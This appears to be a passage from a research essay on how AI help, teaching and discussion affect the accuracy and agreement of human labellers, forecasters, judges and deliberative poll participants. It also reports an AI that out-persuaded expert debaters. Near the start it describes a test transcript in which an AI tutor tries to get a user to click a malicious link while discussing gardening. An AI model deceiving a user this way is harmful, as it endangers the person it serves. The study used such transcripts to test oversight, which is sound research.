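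In the other kind of help, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, people answered those on which it had low confidence, and it combined the answers into a final one. This helped with questions that required several separate facts, but it failed on all 17 test questions about deceptive assistants. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the question into ten smaller ones about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so participants could not have corrected the final answer, however much they knew.

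Participants without help from GPT-5-mini could still use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them entirely, so the study did not compare AI help with no AI help. Everyone rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers used these ratings when choosing between human and AI answers. They did not report whether either kind of help made people more confident.

### When the helper knows more than the person

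*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better alone, but when the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. This pattern helps explain why the 280 hard sentences were a promising place to start.

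One research team in Vaccaro and colleagues' review used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. This would explain the bird result, but they did not test it directly.

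If they are right, teaching people about the subject could both improve their own verdicts and help them spot the AI's mistakes. The third wave of the DeepMind study offers little support for the second benefit. People in that wave were better at the task than before, but the fullest display still made them do worse than they did alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers newer systems than their earlier review. It used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made unnoticed mistakes, but the agreement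 with the earlier review is reassuring.

The 2024 review found no significant difference between AI that explained itself and AI that didn't, while the 2026 review found that people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. Neither finding settles whether a company should show labellers the AI's reasoning, because an average gain can hide a loss on the cases where the AI is wrong. Both reviews concern how well people performed, and the "confidence" considered in the 2024 review was the AI's, as shown to participants, not their own.

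### Critiques of AI-written answers

In an earlier form of help, AI pointed out possible flaws and left people to check them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labellers at OpenAI to find faults in summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms written by a language model and could adopt any with a click.

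In some summaries, another person had planted a flaw and tried to make it hard to notice. Labellers found the flaw 27 per cent of the time on their own and 45 per cent with the model's criticisms. This is good evidence that the criticisms helped, because the person who planted the flaw knew what it was.

The labellers might also have become readier to accept any complaint. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73 per cent of the criticisms valid when labellers worked alone and 71 per cent when they had help, so quality hardly fell. But with help, valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Labellers left about 85 per cent of the criticisms they adopted unedited, so they were passing on the model's words, though in many cases those words were right and easy to check against the text.

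Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to rate the quality of each summary and the severity of each flaw, but not how sure they were. With help, the average rating of model-written summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These summaries had no planted flaws, so the lower rating could reflect either a harsher standard or real faults that labellers had missed before.

Developers also need labellers to do more than find flaws. The researchers had first tried critiques on a different task, in which labellers chose the better of two answers. Verdicts of this kind are used to train reward models. The researchers treated the combined verdicts of five unaided people as the right answer. Critiques written by people made a single labeller's choices significantly more accurate, but critiques written by the model brought only a small gain that could have been due to chance. The researchers gave up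 on that task because detecting any effect took so much labelling.

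## Does teaching make judgments more alike, and is that a gain?

A company can measure agreement among its labellers without knowing who is right, so a rise in agreement after a lesson doesn't by itself show that their judgments improved. Whether they did depends on how the lesson changed the labellers' mistakes.

### Measuring agreement

Two labellers will agree on many answers by luck. If each flags a random 10 per cent, they agree on 82 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p_o is the share of answers on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each of them flags, then

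κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, which is what the two random labellers get. The formula doesn't use the correct labels, so two labellers who both passed every bad answer and flagged every good one would have a kappa of 1.

A group can also reach good verdicts when its members agree only modestly. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six people labelled TikTok material for hate speech. Their agreement was between 0.43 and 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. An expert who had not seen their labels then judged 120 of the items and matched the majority verdict on 88.3 per cent of them. That is a kappa of 0.73, which implies that chance would have produced about 57 per cent agreement. The expert agreed with the group more than its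 members agreed with one another, probably because the majority outvoted individual labellers' mistakes. However, one expert's opinion is only a rough substitute for ground truth, especially on hate speech.

### Five labellers and a majority vote

Suppose five labellers judge each answer, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and the company takes the majority verdict. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

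10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

(With five overseers, there are ten ways to choose the three who are right and five ways to choose the four.) Now suppose a lesson leaves each overseer right 70 per cent of the time but makes them all make the same mistakes. They are then all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

| | One labeller right | Majority of five right | Kappa between two labellers |
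|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson, independent mistakes | 70% | 83.7% | 0.16 |
| After a lesson that gives all five the same mistakes | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |
| After a lesson that improves each labeller, independent mistakes | 80% | 94.2% | 0.36 |

The kappas are calculated on the assumption that half the answers are bad and that labellers are equally likely to misjudge good and bad ones. A company that chose whichever of the two lessons had the higher kappa would pick the one that made its verdicts worse.

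The harmful lesson would also make the company overconfident, because unanimity would no longer be strong evidence that the labellers were right. Before the lesson, all five agreed on only 17 per cent of the answers, but they were right on 98.6 per cent of those. After it, they always agreed and were wrong 30 per cent of the time. In the TikTok study, the expert agreed with 96.3 per cent of the unanimous verdicts, but a company could not count on such a figure once its labellers had all learned from the same two pages.

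A lesson that gives all labellers the same mistakes can still improve the majority verdict if it makes each labeller much more accurate. In this example, it would have to raise individual accuracy above 83.7 per cent. If only one person judges each answer, any rise in her accuracy improves the verdicts. But even then, shared mistakes do more damage than scattered ones if the company trains a model on the verdicts, because the model can learn a shared mistake as a rule, while scattered mistakes partly cancel out across thousands of verdicts.

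### Opinions in 21 deliberative polls

Researchers can't count mistakes in most deliberative polls, but they can check whether discussion made opinions more alike. In *Deliberative Distortions*, the paper that defines the full-consideration attitude, Luskin and colleagues did this for 21 polls, most of them in Britain and the United States. The polls included 372 small groups and 139 issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs.

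For each combination, they calculated *homogenization*, the fall in the spread of opinions within the group:

H = s₁ − s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the members' opinions before and after the poll, on a scale from 0 to 1. H reaches its maximum of 0.5 if half the group starts at each extreme and everyone ends with the same opinion. A negative H means that opinions spread out.

The average H was 0.013. Luskin and colleagues show how small that is with an imaginary group of twenty people whose opinions range from 0.2 to 1. If one person at each end moves 0.1 towards the middle and nobody else moves, H is 0.015. Opinions converged in 59.5 per cent of the combinations.

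They also looked for two other effects that people fear from group discussion. On average, groups moved 0.022 towards the middle of the scale rather than becoming more extreme. They also did not adopt the views of their more advantaged members. Average movement towards the initial views of men, the better educated and the better off was between −0.015 and 0.008, depending on how the researchers defined advantage.

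These averages are small even though participants did change their opinions. Participants moved an average of 0.203 per issue, counting movement in either direction (the mean gross change), while the average opinion moved 0.092 (the mean net change). On a five-point scale, a gross change of that size is roughly what would result if two-thirds of the participants changed their answer.

Luskin and colleagues infer that participants mostly weighed the merits of the arguments. If people had changed their minds to win approval or avoid disagreement, groups should have converged and moved towards an extreme, and articulate, confident members should have swayed the rest. Learning, by contrast, might bring people together on one issue and divide them on another, so its effects on the spread of opinion should roughly cancel out across many issues.

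But a small average effect could also come from opposite movements that cancel out. Large opposite movements in different groups are unlikely, because the individual values of H cluster tightly around zero. Opposite movements within a group are harder to rule out. A hesitant member might move towards her neighbours to fit in while a new fact drives two others apart, leaving the spread unchanged. H also can't detect a change when all members of a group shift by the same amount. If three people at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 all give in to the same forceful speaker and end at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, H is exactly zero.

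The result may not apply to other kinds of group either. Organisers of deliberative polls discourage shows of hands, collect final opinions on private questionnaires, and do not ask participants to reach a decision. Luskin and colleagues credit these features for the lack of convergence, and acknowledge that other designs sometimes produce a lot of it. A jury that has to reach a verdict is under much more pressure to agree.

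### Who ends up agreeing with whom

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked for changes in opinion that cannot be detected from the spread of opinions alone. They used two large online polls run with Meta, one in 2022 about bullying and harassment in virtual worlds and one in 2023 about generative AI. Both polls had randomly assigned comparison groups who only answered the two surveys.

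They measure *opinion mixing* with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares every pair of people before and after. It equals the share of pairs who stayed in the same order minus the share who swapped, so a lower τ means more mixing. If three people move from 2, 5 and 8 on the scale to 4, 5 and 6, τ is 1 because every pair stayed in the same order. If they end at 6, 5 and 4 instead, the final spread is the same, but τ is −1 because every pair swapped.

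| | Took part in 2022 | Surveys only, 2022 | Took part in 2023 | Surveys only, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Typical change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the typical figures are medians across the questions. Participants mixed more than the comparison group on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people reconsidered their positions rather than simply converging.

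The effect is consistent but small. A τ of 0.296 means that about 35 of every 100 pairs swapped places without any discussion, and a τ of 0.248 raises that to about 38. Most of the reshuffling therefore happens because people answer differently the second time for reasons unrelated to the event.

Conformity can also produce mixing, because Goyal and colleagues calculated τ across all participants rather than within each small group. Suppose one group has people at 2 and 6 and another has people at 5 and 9. If the members of each group meet in the middle without weighing any arguments, the first pair ends at 4 and the second at 7. The person who started at 6 is now below the person who started at 5.

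The variance figures are harder to explain by conformity alone. In 2022 opinions across the whole poll spread out on 39 per cent of the questions. They should have become more alike if members of the randomly formed groups had only moved towards one another, so some discussions probably gave people reasons to disagree. In 2023 opinions usually converged, and by somewhat more than in the comparison group.

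The comparison groups also suggest that discussion itself may have caused hardly any convergence in the 21 polls. Answering twice was enough to reduce variance by 6 or 7 per cent, which lowers the standard deviation by about 3 per cent. In the imaginary group of twenty, that would give an H of about 0.008, more than half the average that Luskin and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, because the polls were different and one study measured spread within small groups and the other across everyone.

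To see what changed people's opinions, Goyal and colleagues had AI models score 6,232 remarks from a third poll, run with American colleges and universities. The more support people in a room voiced for a proposal, the more the room's opinion moved towards it. Participants who said nothing about the proposal showed the same pattern. The link was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples or anecdotes, but the novelty of their points made no clear difference. This fits persuasion by good reasons, though repeated arguments could also persuade partly by showing how many others accept them. The poll had no comparison group, and the support may have come from people who were already changing their minds.

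### People who move together

Random seating gives better evidence of how a group affects its members. Esterling and colleagues studied an event in June 2010 at which Americans in nineteen cities spent a day discussing the national debt. The organisers shuffled cards to seat 2,793 people at 339 tables, so friends or like-minded people choosing to sit together cannot explain why views changed differently from table to table.

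People moved in the political direction their table leaned, whether conservative or liberal. Conservatives among conservatives and liberals among liberals did not become especially extreme. Views on particular proposals, such as cutting defence spending, also moved together within a table, more than the members' general politics could explain.

Esterling and colleagues argue that this was persuasion, not conformity, because participants filled in the last survey privately at the end of the day and so had no reason to please their table. Privacy removes the motive to pretend, but someone who has concluded that nine other people can't all be wrong will give the same answer in private. Esterling and colleagues also found that participants who rated the discussion as informative were more likely to accept policies from the other side, such as spending cuts for liberals and taxing the rich for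 conservatives. That suggests people were listening to reasons, although the ratings were self-reported.

Together the studies suggest that discussion moves neighbours' views in the same direction without necessarily bringing them closer together. An H near zero therefore doesn't guarantee that people judged independently. In the majority-vote example, the harm came from labellers making mistakes on the same answers. If a persuasive neighbour had misled everyone at a table judging medical answers, their votes would have been wrong on the same answers too, even if some people remained surer than others. The same influence would have improved all their votes if the neighbour had been right.

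### When less scatter meant better forecasts

It is easier to judge whether reduced scatter is a gain in forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. From 2011 to 2015 the Good Judgment Project, a research team, competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. Its volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership by the end of the year. The team randomly assigned some of them to training that took no more than an hour. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, average estimates from several sources, and watch for biases such as overconfidence.

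Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four years, by 6 to 12 per cent. Mellers et al. found that training improved both calibration and resolution, so forecasters didn't just learn to state more cautious numbers. In the final year, the forecasts that trained people justified by citing similar past events were among the most accurate. Starting from past events could plausibly make forecasts both more accurate and more alike, since everyone who looks up the same record begins from the same number.

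In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) divided forecasters' errors into three parts to find out how the training had worked. Their example is a forecaster predicting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. If she knows nothing else, she should say 25 per cent.

- *Bias* is a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. If she wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, she will say 36 per cent.
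- *Information* is variation in her forecasts that follows the outcome. If she sees the first toss, she will say 0 after tails and 50 per cent after heads.
- *Noise* is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. If someone shows her an unrelated toss and she mistakes it for the first one, she will again say 0 half the time and 50 per cent half the time.

The informed forecaster and the one who saw the wrong coin produce the same scatter of forecasts, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.125 and the second 0.25, worse than the 0.1875 she would get by always saying 25 per cent. Removing scatter helps the second forecaster and harms the first, so we can't tell from the amount of scatter alone whether a lesson that reduced it helped.

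For real events, Satopää and colleagues assume a hidden quantity, Z\*, that is above zero when the event happens, and treat each forecaster as having an imperfect impression of it, Z. Then

bias = average of Z − average of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

The covariance measures how much the impression rises and falls with the truth. Information runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing, to 1, for someone who knows everything relevant. The table compares untrained and trained people who worked alone, using their forecasts on 191 questions 30 days before each outcome was settled.

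| | Untrained | Trained | Improvement in Brier score from this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.8% |
| Information | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.0% |
| Noise | 0.91 | 0.70 | 6.2% |

The designers meant the training to reduce bias, but nearly all of the gain came from reducing noise. Trained forecasters seem to have drawn no more information from the news than untrained ones. They were less swayed by irrelevant things, or turned their hunches into numbers more consistently. Reducing noise can still improve resolution, because forecasts that vary less at random better separate likely events from unlikely ones.

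"Noise" here covers more than disagreement between people. Overconfidence counts as noise in the model, so a lesson that only taught people to avoid extreme probabilities would also appear to reduce noise. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term may also include systematic errors the model leaves out. Many forecasters can also share the same noise, for instance when they all believe the same false rumour.

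Averaging can remove noise that differs from person to person, without any teaching. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, reports that simple averaging of forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. If forecasters' noise were fully independent, averaging the impressions of five untrained people would cut it from 0.91 to about 0.18, far below the 0.70 that training achieved. This kind of training therefore matters most when one person decides alone. A group that already averages its members' judgments would gain more from a lesson that gave them information they lacked.

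The training also differed from the doctor's lesson on head injuries because it taught a general method and left forecasters to find their own facts about Serbia or Syria. This gave them few opportunities to pick up the same factual mistake. The doctor's lesson gives labellers the facts, including the wrong one about patients who never lost consciousness.

### Rules written to make labellers agree

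People who write guidelines for labellers often want the labellers to agree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish between asking labellers for their own views, as in a survey, and asking them to apply "one specific belief" set out in the guidelines. To test the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

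| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The definition with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. The short definition did not increase agreement, and people who had only this definition disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their own opinions. Detailed rules made people judge more alike.

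Röttger and colleagues do not claim that the detailed guidelines made the labels truer, since they hold that there is no single objective truth about what is hateful. Agreement may still be a gain for a social media company, which has chosen a policy and wants the same post to get the same treatment whoever checks it. The rules are also easier to criticise than twenty private opinions. But a policy on a medical question can be wrong, and labellers who all apply the doctor's mistake about blood thinners will still have a high kappa.

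Longer rules do not guarantee agreement. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports on six labelling tasks. The task with the longest guidelines, about 27,500 characters, had the least agreement, with at least four labellers choosing the same label on only 44.8 per cent of items. The task with the shortest guidelines, about 3,900 characters, had the most, at 89.9 per cent. The task with the longest guidelines also had by far the longest texts to judge, so the most likely explanation is that hard tasks need more rules, not that rules cause disagreement. Two of the six tasks used medical material but relied on labellers with no medical training, because the rules specified which patterns in the text to look for. Such rules can replace medical knowledge only in cases their authors foresaw.

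Unclear rules can spread mistakes too. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares labels from students, crowdworkers, an expert and AI models. It assumes that clear instructions made the labels more consistent but does not test this. It also reports that labellers systematically misread some instructions, and concludes that parts of the guidelines were ambiguous. A majority vote can't remove a mistake when many labellers share the same misreading.

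Examples can teach things their writers didn't intend. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the instructions that researchers gave to crowdworkers for 14 language datasets. On average, 72.7 per cent of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of two to four words, and in ten of the 14 datasets a single pattern covered more than half of the examples. Workers can easily pick up such a pattern and repeat it in the data they produce. Labellers could do something similar with verdicts. If every bad answer in a lesson happened to open with "Don't worry", everyone who took the lesson might learn to distrust reassurance instead of learning which symptoms matter.

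Some teams bring labellers together to discuss their disagreements. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five graduate students in political science divided contributions to a French public consultation into segments and labelled each segment as a statement, a premise or a solution. A third of the way through, four of them met to discuss difficult cases, including some that two people had labelled very differently, and the fifth got a written report. Afterwards, a measure of disagreement about where segments began and ended fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Mean accuracy on the labels rose only from 0.64 to 0.66, though the median rose from 0.63 to 0.77.

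The team credits the meeting, but no comparable group continued without one, so practice could explain some of the change. Discussing disputed cases would also raise agreement whichever side won. To find out whether the meeting improved judgment, researchers would need to score the participants' judgments on new cases against answers they had not helped choose.

A company could trace shared mistakes to their source by asking labellers to record which rule they applied to each answer. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that ordinary methods lose the link between rule and verdict, and cites a project on antisemitism as the only earlier one to require such a record. The record would not always be accurate, because a labeller can choose her verdict first and look for a rule afterwards. Still, if labellers cited the sentence about losing consciousness for most of their wrong verdicts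 on head injuries, the company would know to show that sentence to another doctor.

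## Do the taught come to believe what their teachers believe?

Researchers can detect labellers copying a doctor by checking whether they repeat the doctor's mistakes. They can't identify such mistakes by the organisers of a deliberative poll or the lecturers on a course for judges, because people disagree about which policies and rulings are right. And if the teachers are right, pupils who weigh the evidence and pupils who just accept what they hear will both move towards the teachers' views.

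Suppose a citizen believes that a safety rule saves *b* lives a year, the evidence points to *E*, and her teacher believes *T*. If she closes a share *k* of the gap, her belief changes by

k × (E − b) if she learns from the evidence

k × (T − b) if she adopts the teacher's view

Suppose she starts at 20 and moves halfway toward either the value the evidence supports (*E*) or the teacher's value (*T*). If both are 60, she ends at 40 either way. If *E* is 60 but *T* is 100, she ends at 40 through learning and at 60 through adoption. Researchers can tell the two apart only when *E* and *T* differ, or when they have other information about how she changed her mind.

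### Which way do deliberative polls move people?

Critics on both sides of politics suspect that organisers of public deliberation want particular results. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) quote the judge Richard Posner, who sensed "a power grab by the articulate class". They also cite the progressive economist Dean Baker, who criticised the discussion materials for the 2010 forums on the American national debt, noted that the forums had a prominent conservative funder, and called them a "propaganda exercise".

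If a hidden agenda sways participants, their opinions should shift in the same direction in poll after poll. Gastil and colleagues looked for this pattern in 65 survey statements on which participants' average answer had changed significantly in American, British, Australian and Danish polls. Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated how strongly each statement expressed certain values. The researchers then checked whether statements that expressed a value more strongly had gained more support.

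Support tended to rise for cosmopolitan statements, which look at issues across national borders (correlation 0.21), and for egalitarian (0.17) and collectivist (0.11) ones. The correlation for liberal as opposed to conservative statements was only 0.02, so there was no sign of a general move to the left or right.

These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.21 means that the cosmopolitan rating accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved. Only that result met the usual standard of statistical significance, on a test that looked for movement in one direction. The paper reports that chance would produce the collectivist result about 9 times in 100, but the figure should be about 19 for a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements.

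The pattern was stronger on the 25 statements that made a claim about reality, for example that more free trade means more jobs. The correlation was 0.43 for the cosmopolitan statements among them and 0.53 for the collectivist ones. Gastil and colleagues decided to separate these statements only after seeing their first results, which makes it more likely that the finding arose by chance.

The pollsters had published only the statements on which opinion changed significantly, so the study cannot show how often deliberation changes opinion. Leaving out the small changes also tends to make a correlation look stronger than it is. The 65 statements came from a much smaller number of polls, so one unusual event could have affected several of them. The figure of 0.02 does not prove that the polls are politically neutral, because a sample this small could easily miss a modest drift in either direction.

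### Slanted booklets, slanted talk or one-sided facts

If the drift is real, the briefing materials may have caused it. Organisers reply that they aim to give complete information and expert panels with a range of views. They loosely model their booklets on those of the National Issues Forums, an American discussion programme that helped with the first US poll in 1996. Earlier research on those forums found that people could read an issue in a partisan way without the whole group moving left or right. That finding is mildly reassuring, but Gastil and colleagues rated only the survey statements. They did not examine who wrote or checked the booklets, or whether the booklets and panels were balanced.

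It is also hard to say what a balanced booklet would contain. Most of the measured learning in Manchester came from two facts about prison, which were correct but could both make a reader more lenient. A booklet that stressed reoffending might have been just as accurate and pushed readers the other way. Giving each side the same number of pages doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to choose the facts.

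The discussion could favour some values even if the booklet doesn't. Moderators ask participants to treat one another as equals and think about the common good, which may put egalitarian and collectivist ideas in their minds just before they fill in the questionnaire. Gastil and colleagues add that some conservative arguments, such as that people are responsible for their own misfortune, are uncomfortable to make in front of a diverse group of strangers. If so, participants could have changed their views without learning anything.

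Or the facts may favour one side. If free trade creates jobs, people who learn more about trade should agree more that it does. The stronger results on factual statements fit this explanation, but a slanted booklet could also produce them, since a booklet consists largely of factual claims. Gastil and colleagues wonder whether the shifts were largest on factual statements because the polls emphasised gaining knowledge.

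Their coders rated the values in each statement but not whether it was true. Someone could pick out which of the 25 factual statements research can settle and check whether participants moved towards the true ones, even when these were nationalist or individualist. The overall drift gives only weak support to Sanders's suspicion that the organisers' outlook influenced opinions at Europolis, and this check would provide much better evidence.

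### Judges at the beach

Judges deciding real cases provide stronger evidence that pupils move towards their teachers' views. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) studies the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week course that ran from 1976 to 1998 and had taught about 40 per cent of America's federal judges by 1990. Its founder, the law professor Henry Manne, belonged to the law-and-economics movement, which evaluated legal rules largely by their costs and benefits and had a reputation for favouring free markets. Business foundations and corporations supplied much of the money. Manne recalled asking eleven companies for $10,000 each, in an appeal based mainly on antitrust law, and said all of them gave it.

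The course was popular with judges appointed by presidents of both parties. They stayed at a beachside hotel at the course's expense and could bring their families, but the course was also demanding. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, wrote that the teaching was "far more intense than the Florida sun".

A list of lecturers can look balanced even when one side gets all the topics that matter. The lecturers on this course included both the free-market economist Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson. But Samuelson usually talked about personal investment, and Orley Ashenfelter, another of the less conservative lecturers, explained how the weather predicts the price of wine. George Priest, who regularly taught on the course, said that a liberal economist teaching supply and demand "is hardly dangerous".

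Judges who chose to attend the course differed from those who never did, so Ash and colleagues compared only judges who attended at some point. They measured how each judge's rulings changed after the course, then subtracted the change over the same years among colleagues on the same court who had already attended or would attend later. For example, if a judge went from opposing regulators in 40 per cent of cases to opposing them in 60 per cent, while those colleagues went from 40 to 44 per cent, the estimated effect would be 16 percentage points. Courts mostly assign cases at random, so a change in the kinds of cases a judge heard is unlikely to explain the effect. For about its first ten years, the course was full and admitted applicants in the order they applied, so judges had less control over when they attended.

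| Outcome | Estimated change after the course |
|---|---|
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 to 17 points |
| Prison sentences, all crimes | +6 points |
| Prison sentences, crimes other than drug crimes | +8 points |
| Prison sentences, drug crimes | +4 points (could be chance) |
| Length of sentence | +19.6% |

Judges also used more economic language in their opinions. The estimates for prison come from about a million criminal sentences in the lower federal courts, and those for agencies from appeals. In a smaller set of appeals that experts had classified by hand, judges who had attended voted more conservatively in economic cases, but not clearly so in others.

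In most versions of the analysis, attenders' votes on agencies were already shifting relative to their colleagues' in the three years before the course, so some judges may have enrolled because their views were changing. This earlier shift disappears under several reasonable adjustments while the effect of the course remains, but Ash and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation. The effect on agency votes disappears when courts and years with more cases are given more weight. A causal effect is still the most likely explanation, because the judges' language, agency votes and sentences all changed, but its exact size is uncertain.

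### Influence without proof of better judgment

None of these changes shows that the judges became better at judging. A vote against the Environmental Protection Agency is right in some cases and wrong in others, and the researchers counted only how often judges cast one. In the terms used for labellers, they measured something close to the criterion rather than sensitivity.

The other signs of quality are mixed. Baye and Wright found that parties were less likely to appeal against trained judges' antitrust decisions. This may be because the decisions were better, or because the losing side expected to face appeal judges who had taken the same course. By the late 1990s, about half of all federal appeals had at least one such judge on the panel. Later judges did not cite attenders' opinions more often than before. Although the course covered basic statistics, attenders did not use statistical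 language more afterwards and may have used it less.

The harsher sentences are the most revealing result, because economics does not clearly recommend them. A judge who weighs costs and benefits might lengthen sentences to deter crime, or shorten them because prison is expensive and keeps people from working. The course did not emphasise criminal law, so the judges may have picked up a general outlook from their teachers instead of working out a conclusion from what they had learned. Ash and colleagues cite later research suggesting that swift and certain punishment may deter crime better than severe punishment. If so, some judges may have imposed longer sentences because of an idea economists have since revised.

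Friedman always began his lectures with the case for legalising recreational drugs, and Ash and colleagues connect this to the smaller estimated effect on drug sentences. The connection is suggestive, but the difference between 4 and 8 points could be chance. Even a real difference would not show whether the judges trusted Friedman or understood his argument that drug crimes have no victims.

Some of the effect may have come from the judges' contacts after the course rather than from the lessons. The centre that ran the course kept sending judges material and inviting them to events. Among judges with Republican backing, those who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. A judge whose new friends distrust regulators may come to distrust them too, however much economics she remembers from the course.

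### Officials who changed their minds only when the evidence did

An experiment in Pakistan produced a pattern that looks more like learning. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, worked with an academy for newly selected senior officials, whom they call deputy ministers. The officials could ask for a high or low chance of receiving either *Mastering 'Metrics*, a book on how to tell causes from correlations, or a self-help book, and a lottery then decided which one they got. Both groups watched lectures by their book's author, wrote essays about the book and discussed it in a workshop.

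Four to six months later, those who studied causes scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's own exams on research methods and public policy. They were willing to spend four times as much public money as before on a randomised trial, but half as much as before on a study of correlations. The amount they would pay for senior officials' advice did not change.

The researchers then asked the officials to choose between treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms and building school computer labs, a decision the government faced at the time. Before choosing, the officials estimated how much the treatment would raise earnings and other work outcomes in adulthood. They then read a summary of a randomised trial that put the benefit at 13 per cent, and chose again. Among those trained in causal evidence, the share who chose the treatment rose from 40 to 80 per cent. Only people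 who had guessed below 13 per cent changed their choice. Reading about the trial made no difference to the self-help group's choices, and some people's estimates moved away from the trial's result.

Pupils who had only picked up an enthusiasm for the treatment would have had no reason to wait for a number before choosing it. The researchers had also suggested choosing the computer labs, so anyone trying to please them would have chosen the labs. This is better evidence of learning than anything in the study of judges.

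It doesn't rule out adoption, however, because the officials may have fully adopted the lesson's central belief that randomised trials deserve trust. People who had guessed above 13 per cent probably favoured the treatment already, so they had little room to move towards it. If so, an official who accepted any trial without question would have behaved in exactly the same way. The researchers could have tested this by showing some officials a badly run trial, or one with a result their lecturers would dislike.

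The training did not seem to change the officials' wider values. They were as willing as the others to visit an orphanage or volunteer in a poor school. A World Bank blog post on the experiment joked that they had not been reading a book by University of Chicago economists. The Manne courses did take their approach largely from Chicago. People taught how to check a claim may be freer to disagree with their teacher than people taught which policies cost too much.

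### AI against debating champions

AI systems can now teach and persuade at the same time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a person. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

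| Who argued for the policy | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but their improvement could have been chance. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage seems to come mostly from volume, as it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, compared with 12 when restricted.

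In a separate test, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by about 7 pence. Five to ten months later, the AI's 12.9-point effect on policy views had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

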